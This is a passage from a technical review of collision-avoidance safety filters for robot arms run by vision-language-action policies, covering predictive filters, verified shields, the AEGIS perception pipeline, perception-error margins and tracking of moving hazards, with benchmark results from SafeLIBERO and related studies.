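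The requirement on the final state is essential. In the passage, a filter that only required three collision-free steps would permit the move to cell 2, because the trolley can't force a collision until the fourth step. Requiring the plan to end in the bay blocks the move.

For an arm, the final state is usually a standstill. Suppose a hand moves toward a glass at 0.30 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², and its predictive filter runs at 20 Hz. One more step at full speed covers 1.5 cm and braking takes another 4.5 cm, so the filter passes the command only if the hand is at least 6 cm from the edge of the keep-out region. At 5 cm, it rejects a command that a velocity barrier with a gain of 10 would pass. A barrier with a gain of 2 would start slowing the hand at 15 cm. If the braking figure is accurate, the predictive filter allows fast motion closer to the glass than the barrier with a gain of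 2 does, and still leaves room to stop.

Runtime assurance relies on a separate backup controller. A monitor lets the policy run while the backup could still take over safely, and switches to the backup before it loses that ability. The backup can be simple because it doesn't have to do the task, but what it can do determines how much the monitor must restrict the policy. A backup that drives to the bay protects a robot in cell 3, while one that only stands still doesn't protect it anywhere in the passage, since the trolley may keep coming.

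*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) compared two levels of safety checks on a learned policy's actions, using 600 simulated episodes per configuration on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten manipulation tasks. Collisions occurred in 18% of episodes without a check, 11% with a one-step geometric check and 4% with a fuller check that also required room to brake. Task success hardly changed (54%, 53% and 55%), but the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck rose from 12% to 14% and then 17%. The fuller check also covers joint limits and the whole volume that the robot sweeps through, so the drop in collisions from 11% to 4% can't be attributed to the braking requirement alone.

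When a learned model ranked 16 candidate action chunks and the robot executed the highest-ranked one that passed the safety check, success rose to 62% and the share of stuck episodes fell to 9%. On the robot's own computer, the check took 14 milliseconds, and the complete decision, including the ranking, typically took 590 milliseconds. Zhong and colleagues run the ranking separately so that the check never has to wait for it.

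### Safe actions that prevent the task from finishing

A robot stalled at the edge of a keep-out region is safe, but it will never finish its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer et al., 2026) uses the term "safe dead end" for an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. The definition depends on the policy, since a different controller might still succeed from the same position.

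In its simplest form, their ideal rule multiplies the probability that the policy gives an action by the probability that the same policy will then finish safely. They call this approach feasible-future decoding and illustrate it with four actions:

| Action | Policy's probability | Passes the immediate check | Chance of safe completion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | No | 0 | 0 |
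| Safe dead end | 8/27 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Poor route | 2/27 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/54 |
| Good route | 1/27 | Yes | 1 | 1/27 |

The policy assigns the highest probability to the unsafe shortcut. A filter that removes the shortcut and takes the next most likely action ends up in the dead end. The product selects the good route, which has the lowest probability under the policy.

A robot can't calculate the chance of safe completion exactly, so the practical version, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It leaves the policy's weights fixed and intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision, or to end the task too early. It then ranks up to 13 actions by their likelihood, recent signs of danger and a score that penalizes repetition.

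Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G in the simulated homes used for SafeVLA. Across six combinations of task and policy, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's. On fetching with the policy that had no safety training, the cost fell from 15.1 to 10.8 and the number of successful episodes rose from 84 to 88 out of 172. A simpler method that ranked every action by likelihood and immediate risk cut the cost to 3.0, but it completed the task in only 53 episodes. Much of that reduction may have come from robots giving up early.

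The evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement is weak. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the forward-looking score, in all six settings cost and violations changed too little to distinguish from chance. Another version simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, once per episode. Safe completions rose from 48 to 52 of 172, which is also within the range of chance. VICS-G also relies on the simulator for safety costs and target distances, which a real robot would have to estimate.

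### A small verified network beside a large one

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), by Corsi, Kim and Fox, instead splits the policy in two. In their system, FEARL, a large model reads the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A much smaller network, with two layers of 32 units, combines these with simple sensor readings, such as 11 laser distances, and selects the final action.

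Verification software can check the small network by looking for regions of the input space where the network obeys the safety rules. One rule forbids driving forward when an obstacle ahead is within 20 cm. A region is certified only if the rules hold there for every output the large model could produce, even if it misreads an image. In simulation, the software certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the input space and took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Outside the certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The certificate is statistical and gives 99.99% confidence that the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume.

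| Simulated task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violation rate without shield | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, SmolVLA controller | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

The shield eliminated violations in every task. With SmolVLA, a small VLA model, it overrode only about one step in 88, yet success fell by 12 points. An episode can last 500 steps, so this rate allows several overrides per episode, and one at a bad moment may be enough to send the robot off course. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that a filter doesn't reduce task success.

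On a physical mobile robot, 11 of 18 episodes succeeded both with and without the shield. The shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero. It changed 7.8% of the steps, far more than in simulation.

FEARL's rules apply to one step at a time, so the dead-end problem remains. Indoors, the robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward. An obstacle close on either side rules out driving forward and turning toward that side. In a narrow gap between obstacles, the rules therefore forbid all three actions, and the verification does not show that the robot will stay out of such gaps.

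### When no safe command exists

Like the CBF-QP, these filters can fail to find an acceptable command. The fallback can be to stop, hold the pose, retreat or carry out the nominal command anyway.

Zhong and colleagues have the robot brake to a standstill first. If that isn't enough, it reverses along its recent path to the last state with an acceptable action, then asks for more candidate actions, and finally calls a human operator. They require engineers to verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. Their guarantee doesn't cover loads missing from the model, because a load can change the stopping distance.

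VICS-G does the opposite and executes the policy's own action if no alternative passes its checks. That is defensible for a method that aims only to lower the average cost. A filter meant to guarantee safety can't do this, because it would stop protecting the robot in the states where it has found no safe option.

Stopping can be dangerous when the robot is holding something. If the stop cuts the power, some grippers open and drop what they are holding. Holding the pose with the motors on avoids this, but a robot that freezes while pouring from a jug will keep pouring. Hard braking can also spill hot soup from a pan. In these cases the robot needs a short, verified motion that turns the jug upright or sets the pan down.

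Stopping is also wrong when the arm has pinned a person. Under the spring-like controller described earlier, the force depends on the gap between the gripper and its target. If the gripper traps a hand against a table and stops 3 cm short of its target, a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre makes it press with 30 newtons. Freezing the target maintains that force, and locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. The robot should first move the target back to the gripper's position, which removes the spring force, and then back away along a path it has checked for other people.

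A filter that measures only distances can't distinguish these situations. To choose the right fallback, it also needs data on whether the gripper is holding something and whether the arm is pressing on anything.

### Comparing the options

For an arm driven by a VLA policy, the most practical starting point is probably a one-step barrier combined with a check that the arm has room to brake. This needs no advance calculation over all seven joints, and it accounts for the stopping distance that a velocity barrier leaves out. A discrete shield can handle larger decisions that involve few states, such as whether to enter the passage.

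| Method | Model needed | Computation | Conservatism | Guarantee if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step barrier | Effect of a command on $h$ | Under a millisecond for one simple constraint | Depends on $h$ and the gain | $h$ stays at or above zero if it is a valid CBF |
| Discrete shield | Finite model of the robot and its surroundings | Search in advance, then a lookup | High if the model includes unlikely responses | No violation under any response in the model |
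| Reachability | Continuous motion and possible disturbances | Very heavy in advance for many variables | Lowest if the calculation is exact | No violation from any state in the computed safe set |
| Predictive filter | Simulation of the robot and hazards | Trajectory check for each command | Depends on the continuations it tries | A verified continuation always exists if one exists at the start |
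| Runtime assurance | Region where the backup works | Usually a quick check after advance verification | Depends on the backup's abilities | The backup can always take over safely |
| VICS-G | No motion model, but data on failures, costs and targets | Ranks up to 13 actions when triggered | Low, since it rarely steps in | None |
| FEARL | Rules about simple sensor readings | Up to 55 minutes in advance in simulation, then quick checks | Few overrides, but sometimes a large loss of success | One-step rules hold, apart from a small certification error |

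## Building the safe set from camera images and an instruction

The examples so far assumed that the hazard's position and size were known. A VLA policy outputs neither, so the safety filter must construct a shape from the camera images itself and use it to compute $h$. Hu and colleagues' AEGIS builds this shape once, at the start of an episode, and keeps it fixed while the robot moves.

### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

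AEGIS first uses a vision-language model (GLM-4.5V in the simulations) to identify the hazard. The model receives the instruction and a camera image, and has to name the one object most likely to obstruct the robot. Its answer should include the object's colour and type so that the next step can distinguish it from nearby objects. The prompt can also contain a list of preferred names, which makes the task easier than it would be in an unfamiliar kitchen.

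GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts free-text descriptions, then searches the image for the named object and proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest score. A depth camera supplies the depth $d$ at each pixel $(i, j)$ in the box, and camera geometry converts this into a point in the room:

$$P = R_c\left(d\,K^{-1}\begin{bmatrix} i \\ j \\ 1\end{bmatrix}\right) + t_c$$

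Here $K$ contains the focal length and image centre, and $R_c$ and $t_c$ are the camera's orientation and position. A one-degree error in orientation shifts a point one metre from the camera by 17 mm, so the calibration has to be accurate. One camera sees only the near side of an object, so AEGIS merges the points from two cameras with complementary views.

The box is a rectangle, so it also includes points from the table, the wall and neighbouring objects. AEGIS must remove these points because its last step fits an ellipsoid around every point that remains, and a single stray point 30 cm behind a carton would stretch the ellipsoid to reach it. It drops points outside the robot's workspace, then discards the 20% of the rest that lie farthest from their centre. It then groups the remaining points into clusters and keeps the largest cluster.

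Finally, an optimization program finds the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains the points in that cluster. Nine numbers describe an ellipsoid, so computing with it is fast, but it fits a box-shaped object loosely. The smallest ellipsoid around a box has semi-axes $\sqrt{3}$ times half the box's side lengths. Around a carton 7 cm wide and 20 cm tall, it extends 2.6 cm beyond each side and 7.3 cm above the top. The filter keeps the hand out of this empty space too.

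Perception takes almost all the time, since the quadratic program takes under a millisecond. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran a similar pipeline on a laptop and found that it took about 1.1 seconds to name the hazard and half a second to detect it. Perception is therefore too slow to repeat at every control step, so an obstacle that moves after the first image needs separate tracking.

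### A plane between the hand and the obstacle

AEGIS encloses the hand in an ellipsoid too, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm. There is no simple formula for the distance between two ellipsoids, so Hu and colleagues use a plane. If a plane fits between two shapes, they can't overlap. They take a plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid and let $h$ be the distance from this plane to the nearest point of the obstacle's ellipsoid. Their formula rearranges to

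$$h = n \cdot (p_o - p_h) - \lVert Q_h n \rVert - \lVert Q_o n \rVert$$

where $p_h$ and $p_o$ are the centres of the hand and the obstacle, and $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing toward the obstacle. The matrices $Q_h$ and $Q_o$ contain the sizes and orientations of the ellipsoids. The first term is the distance between the centres along $n$, and the other two subtract how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction.

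Suppose the centre of the carton is 25 cm from the centre of the hand, and the carton's ellipsoid extends 6 cm toward the hand. If the hand's narrow side faces the carton, $h$ is $25 - 6 - 6 = 13$ cm. If the hand turns 90 degrees so that its widest axis points at the carton, $h$ drops to $25 - 6 - 12 = 7$ cm, although neither centre has moved.

The plane must also be able to turn, because a fixed plane would act as a wall across the whole workspace and keep the hand from ever reaching the far side of the carton. AEGIS therefore makes the plane's direction an extra variable, and the quadratic program solves for how to turn the plane together with the command. When the ellipsoids are apart, the largest $h$ over all directions equals the true distance between them, and every other direction gives a smaller value. A badly turned plane can therefore make the filter too cautious, but it can't make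 overlapping ellipsoids appear separate.

### Leaving out the object to grasp

Anything the task requires the robot to touch has to be left out of the keep-out set, at least while the robot is touching it. When the fingers close on a dish, for example, the ellipsoid around the hand overlaps the dish. If the dish had its own barrier, $h$ would be negative at that moment, so the filter would prevent the grasp. The same is true of a basket the hand has to reach into or a drawer it has to open.

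AEGIS guards only the one object that the model names. This leaves the target unguarded, as long as the model doesn't name it, but it also leaves every other object unguarded. If a robot fetches a dish from between a glass and a vase, AEGIS protects either the glass or the vase, but not both.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* follows the opposite rule and treats every movable object as an obstacle except the current target. It identifies the target from the VLA policy's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each part of the image when it computes an action. The team logged these weights over four episodes and picked the one attention head (a component that produces its own set of weights) that most reliably indicated the object the robot needed next. During operation, the filter adds up this head's weights on each object over recent frames and divides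 by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the others, the filter excludes it from the obstacles. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle, which is cautious but also stops the hand from grasping anything until one object stands out.

Reading the weights takes only 0.8 ms, so the target can change during the task. Once the robot has picked up a can of soup, for example, the basket becomes the target and the other cans remain obstacles. However, this filter loses some accuracy. With stationary obstacles, it had collisions in about 27% of episodes, averaged over four groups of tasks and two obstacle levels, compared with about 21% for a filter that used the simulator's own data to place a single ellipsoid around the right obstacle.

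*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) starts from a map of occupied space instead of a list of objects. On the physical robot, a detector draws boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the software clears both boxes from the map, leaving everything else blocked. Clearing a box also removes protection from anything else inside it, such as a glass right against the target plate.

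If the model mistakes the target for the hazard, the filter stops the hand before it reaches the target, and the task stalls. If the model identifies a harmless object as the hazard, the filter keeps the hand away from that object but not from the real obstacle, and the filter's own signals don't show the mistake.

Agarwal observed the second kind of error in 6 of 624 episodes. In all six, the vision-language model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase. The overall collision rate was 22.44% both with the model's names and with corrected captions, so the problem was not visible in the average. All six errors involved the object that the detector had the most trouble finding, so someone who owns such an object could see the failure repeatedly.

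Sometimes the policy reaches for the wrong object even though the filter has identified the obstacle correctly. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues found that after a correction pushed the policy off its path, it tried to pick up objects that the filter kept it from touching. Task success in that group fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, but the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

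### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. They chose four tasks from each of four suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout of the scene, Object varies the item to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long chains several steps together. Each task has two versions, with an obstacle close to the target object at Level I and on the path the robot has to take at Level II. This gives 32 scenes with 50 episodes each, or 1,600 episodes in total. An episode lasts at most 300 control steps (15 seconds at 20 Hz), or 550 steps (27.5 seconds) in the Long suite.

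Each scene has one designated obstacle, so the benchmark suits a method that names exactly one object. It doesn't test scenes with two things to avoid.

The first version of AEGIS let the hand move but not rotate. Hu and colleagues justified this by noting that most of the tasks take place on a tabletop, where the robot can grasp from above. The revised paper adds tests with full motion. Each cell in the table gives the rate for the unfiltered π0.5 policy, then with AEGIS.

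| Suite | Collision-free, translation only | Task success, translation only | Collision-free, full motion | Task success, full motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 73.3% | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 23.8% → 81.5% | 54.3% → 75.3% | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 23.0% → 74.8% | 53.8% → 80.3% | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 12.8% → 79.6% | 35.8% → 43.8% | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
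| Average | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

The filter greatly reduced collisions in every suite and raised task success in most of them. The exception is the Long suite with full motion, where success fell by 8 points, from 54.3% to 46.3%. With translation only, success in the same suite rose by 8 points, from 35.8% to 43.8%, but mainly because removing rotation had already lowered the unfiltered policy's success. The translation-only figures therefore make the filter look more helpful on long tasks than it is. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to avoidance manoeuvres that leave the hand in positions the policy rarely saw in training.

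Two other teams have rerun AEGIS on the benchmark with the same policy. Agarwal found collisions in 83.44% of episodes without the filter and 30.75% with it, so 69.25% of the filtered episodes were collision-free, almost exactly the original figure. Wilkinson and colleagues got 73.0%. They gave AEGIS the obstacle's true name, ran it at 100 Hz and used slightly different success criteria. In their test, AEGIS no longer lowered success on the Long suite, where the policy scored 39.5% without it and 45.0% with it. The safety gain therefore looks solid, but the effect on long tasks seems to depend on the details of the test.

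Results also vary widely between scenes, so the averages are a poor guide to how the filter would perform on a particular job. In the translation-only tests, the robot put a bowl on top of a cabinet without any collisions at either level. When it had to put chocolate pudding into a basket at Level I, it succeeded in 92% of episodes, but only 32% of episodes were free of collisions.

A later paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, 2026), reports higher rates on SafeLIBERO, with 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success. Its method constrains whole action chunks instead of single commands, and the gains over single-step methods were largest on the long tasks. Hu and colleagues tried AEGIS on a physical Franka arm, using two tasks with two obstacle levels each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered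 one avoided them, but they present this comparison as a video, which gives little evidence of how often the filter would fail.

### The theorem and the pipeline

The safety theorem for AEGIS assumes that an ellipsoid fully encloses the obstacle, but the pipeline's clean-up step, which discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, can break this assumption. For a cylindrical tin 16 cm tall and 7 cm across, with camera points spread evenly over its side, the clean-up removes a 1.6 cm band at the top and bottom. The ellipsoid around the remaining points rises above the middle of the lid, but at the height of the rim it is only 5.9 cm across. The rim therefore sticks out by about 5 mm all the way round, and a gripper that comes down from above may touch it first. The ellipsoid around the gripper is somewhat larger than the gripper itself, which may absorb an error of this size. The error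 could be larger for a handle or a long spout, because most of its points are far from the centre and the clean-up could remove it altogether.

The step is still hard to omit, because stray background points could otherwise inflate AEGIS's ellipsoid until it covered the target too. But cutting a fixed share of the points also removes real surface from an object with no stray points around it.

Agarwal's measurements suggest that perception accounts for the smaller part of the collisions that remain with the filter on, although Hu and colleagues blame mainly perception for them. Agarwal tested a filter that, like AEGIS, guards only the end effector. Collisions occurred in 31.31% of episodes when the obstacle's shape came from camera images and in 21.94% when the exact shape came from the simulator, a drop of roughly 9 percentage points. *Your Model Already Knows* reports about the same rate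 as the latter for its single-ellipsoid filter, which also used simulator data and guarded only the end effector.

Most of the other collisions probably involve parts the theorem doesn't cover, such as the wrist, the forearm or an object in the gripper. In some, the robot may not have touched the obstacle, since Agarwal counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm for any reason. A filter of this kind would therefore still have collisions in about one episode in five, even with a perfect camera.

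### A margin for perception error

AEGIS computes $h$ as if the estimated shape and position were exact. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, show how to put the error into the barrier condition itself. The ordinary condition is $a \cdot u + b \ge 0$, where $a$ and $b$ both depend on the state. The filter has only an estimate $\hat x$ of the state, but suppose the error is never larger than $\epsilon$. Then the true $a$ differs from the computed one by at most $\ell_a \epsilon$, and the true $b$ by at most $\ell_b \epsilon$, where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ limit how fast $a$ and $b$ change with the state. Subtracting the worst case gives

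$$a(\hat x)\cdot u + b(\hat x) - \epsilon\left(\ell_b + \ell_a \lVert u \rVert\right) \ge 0$$

Any command that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, as long as that state lies within the error bound. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the test reduces to the ordinary condition.

When the hand is 5 cm from the edge of a keep-out region with a radius of 10 cm, the ordinary filter with a gain of 2 per second allows an approach at 0.10 m/s. For this $h$, $\ell_b$ equals the gain. The direction to the hazard changes fastest at close range, which makes $\ell_a$ one over the radius, or 10 per metre. If the estimated position of the hazard may be wrong by 2 cm, an approach at speed $v$ must satisfy $-v + 0.10 - 0.04 - 0.2v \ge 0$, so the limit falls to 0.05 m/s. The hand comes to rest 2 cm before the estimated edge, as if the keep-out region had grown by the size of the error.

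The term with $\lVert u \rVert$ also restricts motion past the hazard. If the hazard's estimated position is slightly wrong, a command that looks purely sideways may point partly toward the hazard, and this matters more at higher speeds. In the same example, passing sideways at 0.10 m/s requires a distance of 3 cm from the estimated edge instead of 2 cm. If $\epsilon$ grew to the full 10 cm radius, the error terms could cancel the benefit of any retreat, because the filter could no longer determine which direction leads away from the hazard.

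In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway that had to stop within 2 m of its starting point. They compared its camera-based position with more accurate measurements and set the error bound at 0.4 m. When they drove the Segway forward at 1 m/s, the ordinary filter kept the estimated position inside the limit, but the real Segway crossed it. With the error terms added, both the estimated and real positions stayed inside. Adding these terms turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is somewhat harder to solve, but the on-board computer still solved it 250 times a second.

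The main drawback of a margin is that it reduces free space. A 2 cm margin around a sphere with a radius of 10 cm increases the blocked volume by 73%, and a 5 cm margin more than triples it. A 5 cm margin around each of two obstacles narrows the gap between them by 10 cm, and the AEGIS ellipsoid around the hand is already 12 cm across at its narrowest. At Level I of SafeLIBERO, where the obstacle is close to the target, a large margin could put the target out of reach.

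A smaller margin saves space, but the guarantee holds only if the error never exceeds the bound. On the static benchmark, Agarwal measured a median error of 20.8 mm in the centre of the fitted ellipsoid, so a 2 cm bound would be too small in more than half of the cases. Without any error terms in the barrier, shifting the ellipsoid by 25 mm preserved 92.0% of the reduction in collisions, and shifting it by 50 mm preserved 72.6%. The ellipsoids fit loosely, and the empty space inside them probably acts as an unintended margin. A modest margin may therefore be enough for a designer who mainly wants fewer collisions, but a proof needs a bound on the worst error.

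A safety margin cannot practically compensate for a naming error. If AEGIS puts the ellipsoid around the wrong carton, 40 cm from the real obstacle, the margin would have to be at least 40 cm, and the resulting keep-out region would take up most of a table.

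## Covering the whole arm and following moving hazards

Hu and colleagues' AEGIS keeps one ellipsoid around the hand apart from one ellipsoid around a hazard, which it fits at the start of an episode. It therefore doesn't react if the forearm swings toward a glass, or if somebody moves the glass. To follow a moving hazard, a filter needs an extra term in the barrier condition and perception fast enough to keep up. To cover the arm, it needs more shapes and a way to predict how a command for the hand will move the forearm.

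### Adding the hazard's motion

When the hazard moves, $h$ changes even if the robot stands still. The barrier condition then has two parts on its left-hand side:

$$\nabla h \cdot \dot x + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha h$$

The first part comes from the robot's motion and the second from the hazard's. If $h$ is the distance from the hand to the edge of a keep-out region, the second part is minus the speed at which the hazard approaches the hand.

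Suppose $h$ is 0.02 m and the gain is 2 per second, so $h$ may fall at up to 0.04 m/s. If the hazard is still, the hand may approach it at up to 0.04 m/s. If the hazard approaches at 0.05 m/s, that alone exceeds the limit, so the hand must retreat at 0.01 m/s or faster. If the hazard moves away at 0.05 m/s, the hand may follow it at up to 0.09 m/s.

A filter can also update the hazard's position but ignore its velocity. It then treats the hazard as stationary at every step and requires the hand to retreat only after $h$ has dropped below zero. The required retreat speed is $\alpha|h|$, which matches the hazard's speed $v$ once $|h| = v/\alpha$. A hazard moving at 0.05 m/s can therefore push up to 25 mm into the margin with a gain $\alpha$ of 2, or 5 mm with a gain of 10. At 0.5 m/s and a gain of 10, it can push in up to 50 mm, which is more than many margins.

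Dai, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Optimization Based Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, simulate a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m approaching a smaller round robot at 4 m/s. The robot moves aside and continues on its way with the extra term, but collides with the obstacle without it.

The hazard's velocity has to be estimated from noisy measurements. Dai and colleagues use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from a motion model. They then shift the obstacle toward the robot, to roughly the most dangerous position within a chosen number of standard deviations. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) instead subtracts the previous safety function from the current one, corrects for the robot's own movement between the two and smooths the result over time. Smoothing reduces noise but makes the estimate slower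 to reflect sudden movements.

No filter can protect an arm from every moving object. The base can't move out of the way, and a fast object can catch the rest of the arm. Suppose a ball approaches the hand at 1 m/s and the hand can retreat at 0.5 m/s at most. With a gain of 2, the condition has no solution once $h$ is below 25 cm, even if moving sideways would still avoid the ball, because sideways motion doesn't change the distance at that instant. Dai and colleagues make the robot react earlier by enlarging the obstacle in proportion to how fast the gap is closing.

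On a physical Franka arm, the filter avoided a moving 90 by 60 cm board and, in another test, two moving boxes. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the obstacles' positions. A household robot would have to get those positions from one or two cameras of its own.

### Tracking every object

KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, treats every movable object except the policy's current target as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at every control step. A segmentation network outlines the objects in each new image, and KNOWS only moves the centres of the ellipsoids it fitted at the start. If the arm blocks the view of an object, that object's ellipsoid stays at its last known position. Comparing colours helps prevent two objects from swapping identities.

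All of this takes 49.3 ms per step on a workstation with two large graphics cards, just under the 50 ms available at 20 Hz. Segmentation takes 19.3 ms, the quadratic program 11.4 ms, identifying the target 9.4 ms and locating the objects in depth images 9.1 ms.

To test KNOWS, the team added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Each obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The team compared KNOWS with a filter that gets the obstacle's shape and position from the simulator only at the start.

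| Suite, moving obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed estimate | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, fixed estimate | Safe success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

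In three of the four suites, the filter with the fixed estimate was practically useless because the obstacle had moved away from the estimated position. On average, KNOWS cut collisions from 71% with the fixed estimate to 27% and more than doubled safe success.

When the obstacles stood still, KNOWS did worse than the fixed estimate on the long tasks. With the obstacle close to the target object, the collision rate was 45.5% with KNOWS and 32.0% with the fixed estimate. With the obstacle in the robot's path, KNOWS had a higher collision rate (39.5% versus 14.0%) and a lower rate of safe success (24.0% versus 42.5%). This is partly because the fixed estimate came from perfect simulator data. KNOWS also has to recognize each new target during a long task, and every wrong choice removes the protection against an obstacle. The team chose the attention head that identifies the target using only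 episodes from the Spatial suite, so the head may be less reliable on tasks with several stages.

KNOWS updates the obstacles' positions, but its barrier condition has no term for their velocity, so it has the lag described above. It also guards only the hand, and the paper reports occasional collisions of the elbow and upper arm.

### Guarding the wrist and forearm

Agarwal extends AEGIS to five ellipsoids, three along the forearm and two around the gripper and wrist. Each adds a constraint to the same quadratic program. The ellipsoids do not cover the elbow or upper arm.

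The policy commands only the hand, so the filter has to predict how the other parts will move. For part $k$ of the arm, Agarwal uses

$$v_k = J_k\, J_{ee}^{+}\, u$$

where $u$ is the command for the hand. The matrix $J_{ee}^{+}$ converts it into joint velocities, and $J_k$ converts those into the motion of part $k$. The conversion isn't unique, because the arm has seven joints and the command fixes only six numbers. A person can hold a cup still and swing an elbow in the same way. The formula assumes the smallest joint velocities that produce the commanded hand motion, but the robot's controller may choose others, and then the forearm moves differently from the prediction.

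Agarwal tracks the hazard with sparse optical flow, a classical method that finds where a small set of image points has moved. The filter picks points on the hazard in the first image and takes the median of their displacements every five control steps, or every quarter of a second. It converts the median displacement into a position in the room by assuming the hazard stays at its original height. The ellipsoid moves with the hazard but keeps its shape and orientation, so the method suits a carton sliding across a table better than one that somebody lifts or tips over. If the image no longer matches the hazard's original appearance, the ellipsoid stays where it is while the tracker searches nearby.

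Agarwal tested the filter with π0.5 in six simulated conditions: a still hazard, one that circles with a radius of 25 mm, one that moves back and forth over 300 mm, and three that stop after moving 50, 150 or 300 mm. The moving hazards travel at 50 mm/s. Each condition has 624 episodes, and the table shows the averages. OSCBF, in the third row, filters joint torques.

| Filter | Collisions | Task success | Safe success |
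|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The new filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but the difference in safe success was not statistically significant. The reduction in collisions came mostly from the moving hazards. With a still hazard, the collision rate was 21.15% for the new filter and 22.76% for AEGIS. With the hazard that moved 50 mm and stopped, the rates were 25.32% and 42.47%.

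In a separate comparison on the static benchmark, adding ellipsoids around the wrist and forearm to a filter that guarded only the hand lowered collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. When the filter had the hazard's exact shape from the simulator, the same change lowered collisions from 21.94% to 14.44%. Leaving the wrist and forearm unguarded therefore accounts for about a third of the collisions that remain when a hand-only filter has perfect perception.

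Covering more of the arm also adds constraints that can hold it back. In 21.94% of episodes with all five ellipsoids, the robot avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task, compared with 1.50% without a filter. Many of these episodes would have been collisions without the filter, so the figure overstates how many the filter spoiled. Task success was 4 percentage points lower than when the filter guarded only the hand, but the difference was not significant.

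Agarwal also ran the system on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm, with a bottle or box in its way. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It placed the object correctly in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. A person carried the hazard by hand, so its motion can't have been identical each time, but the reduction in contacts is still large for so few trials.

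### Where the tracking filter loses protection

An ablation study replaces or removes parts of a system to find out how much each contributes. Agarwal ran one for the hazard that moves 300 mm and stops.

| Source of the hazard estimate | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Camera images at the start, then frozen | 30.29% |
| Camera images, with repeated detection | 30.13% |
| Camera images at the start, then optical flow | 22.44% |
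| Camera images at the start, then true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

Tracking recovers about two thirds of the protection lost by freezing the estimate. Of the remaining 4 points, a little over half come from tracking errors and the rest from shape errors. These shares are approximate because the frozen and repeatedly detected estimates used a slightly different description to find the hazard. With perfect information, 18.43% of episodes still had a collision, so better cameras would not prevent those.

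Repeated detection failed because the filter accepted a new detection only if it lay within 50 mm of the last accepted position, a limit meant to avoid jumping to another object. Once the hazard had moved farther than that, the filter rejected correct detections too. In 440 of 624 episodes, it never accepted an update. When the hazard stood still, repeated fitting raised collisions by 8.81 points over the frozen estimate, because the ellipsoid's shape varied from one image to the next.

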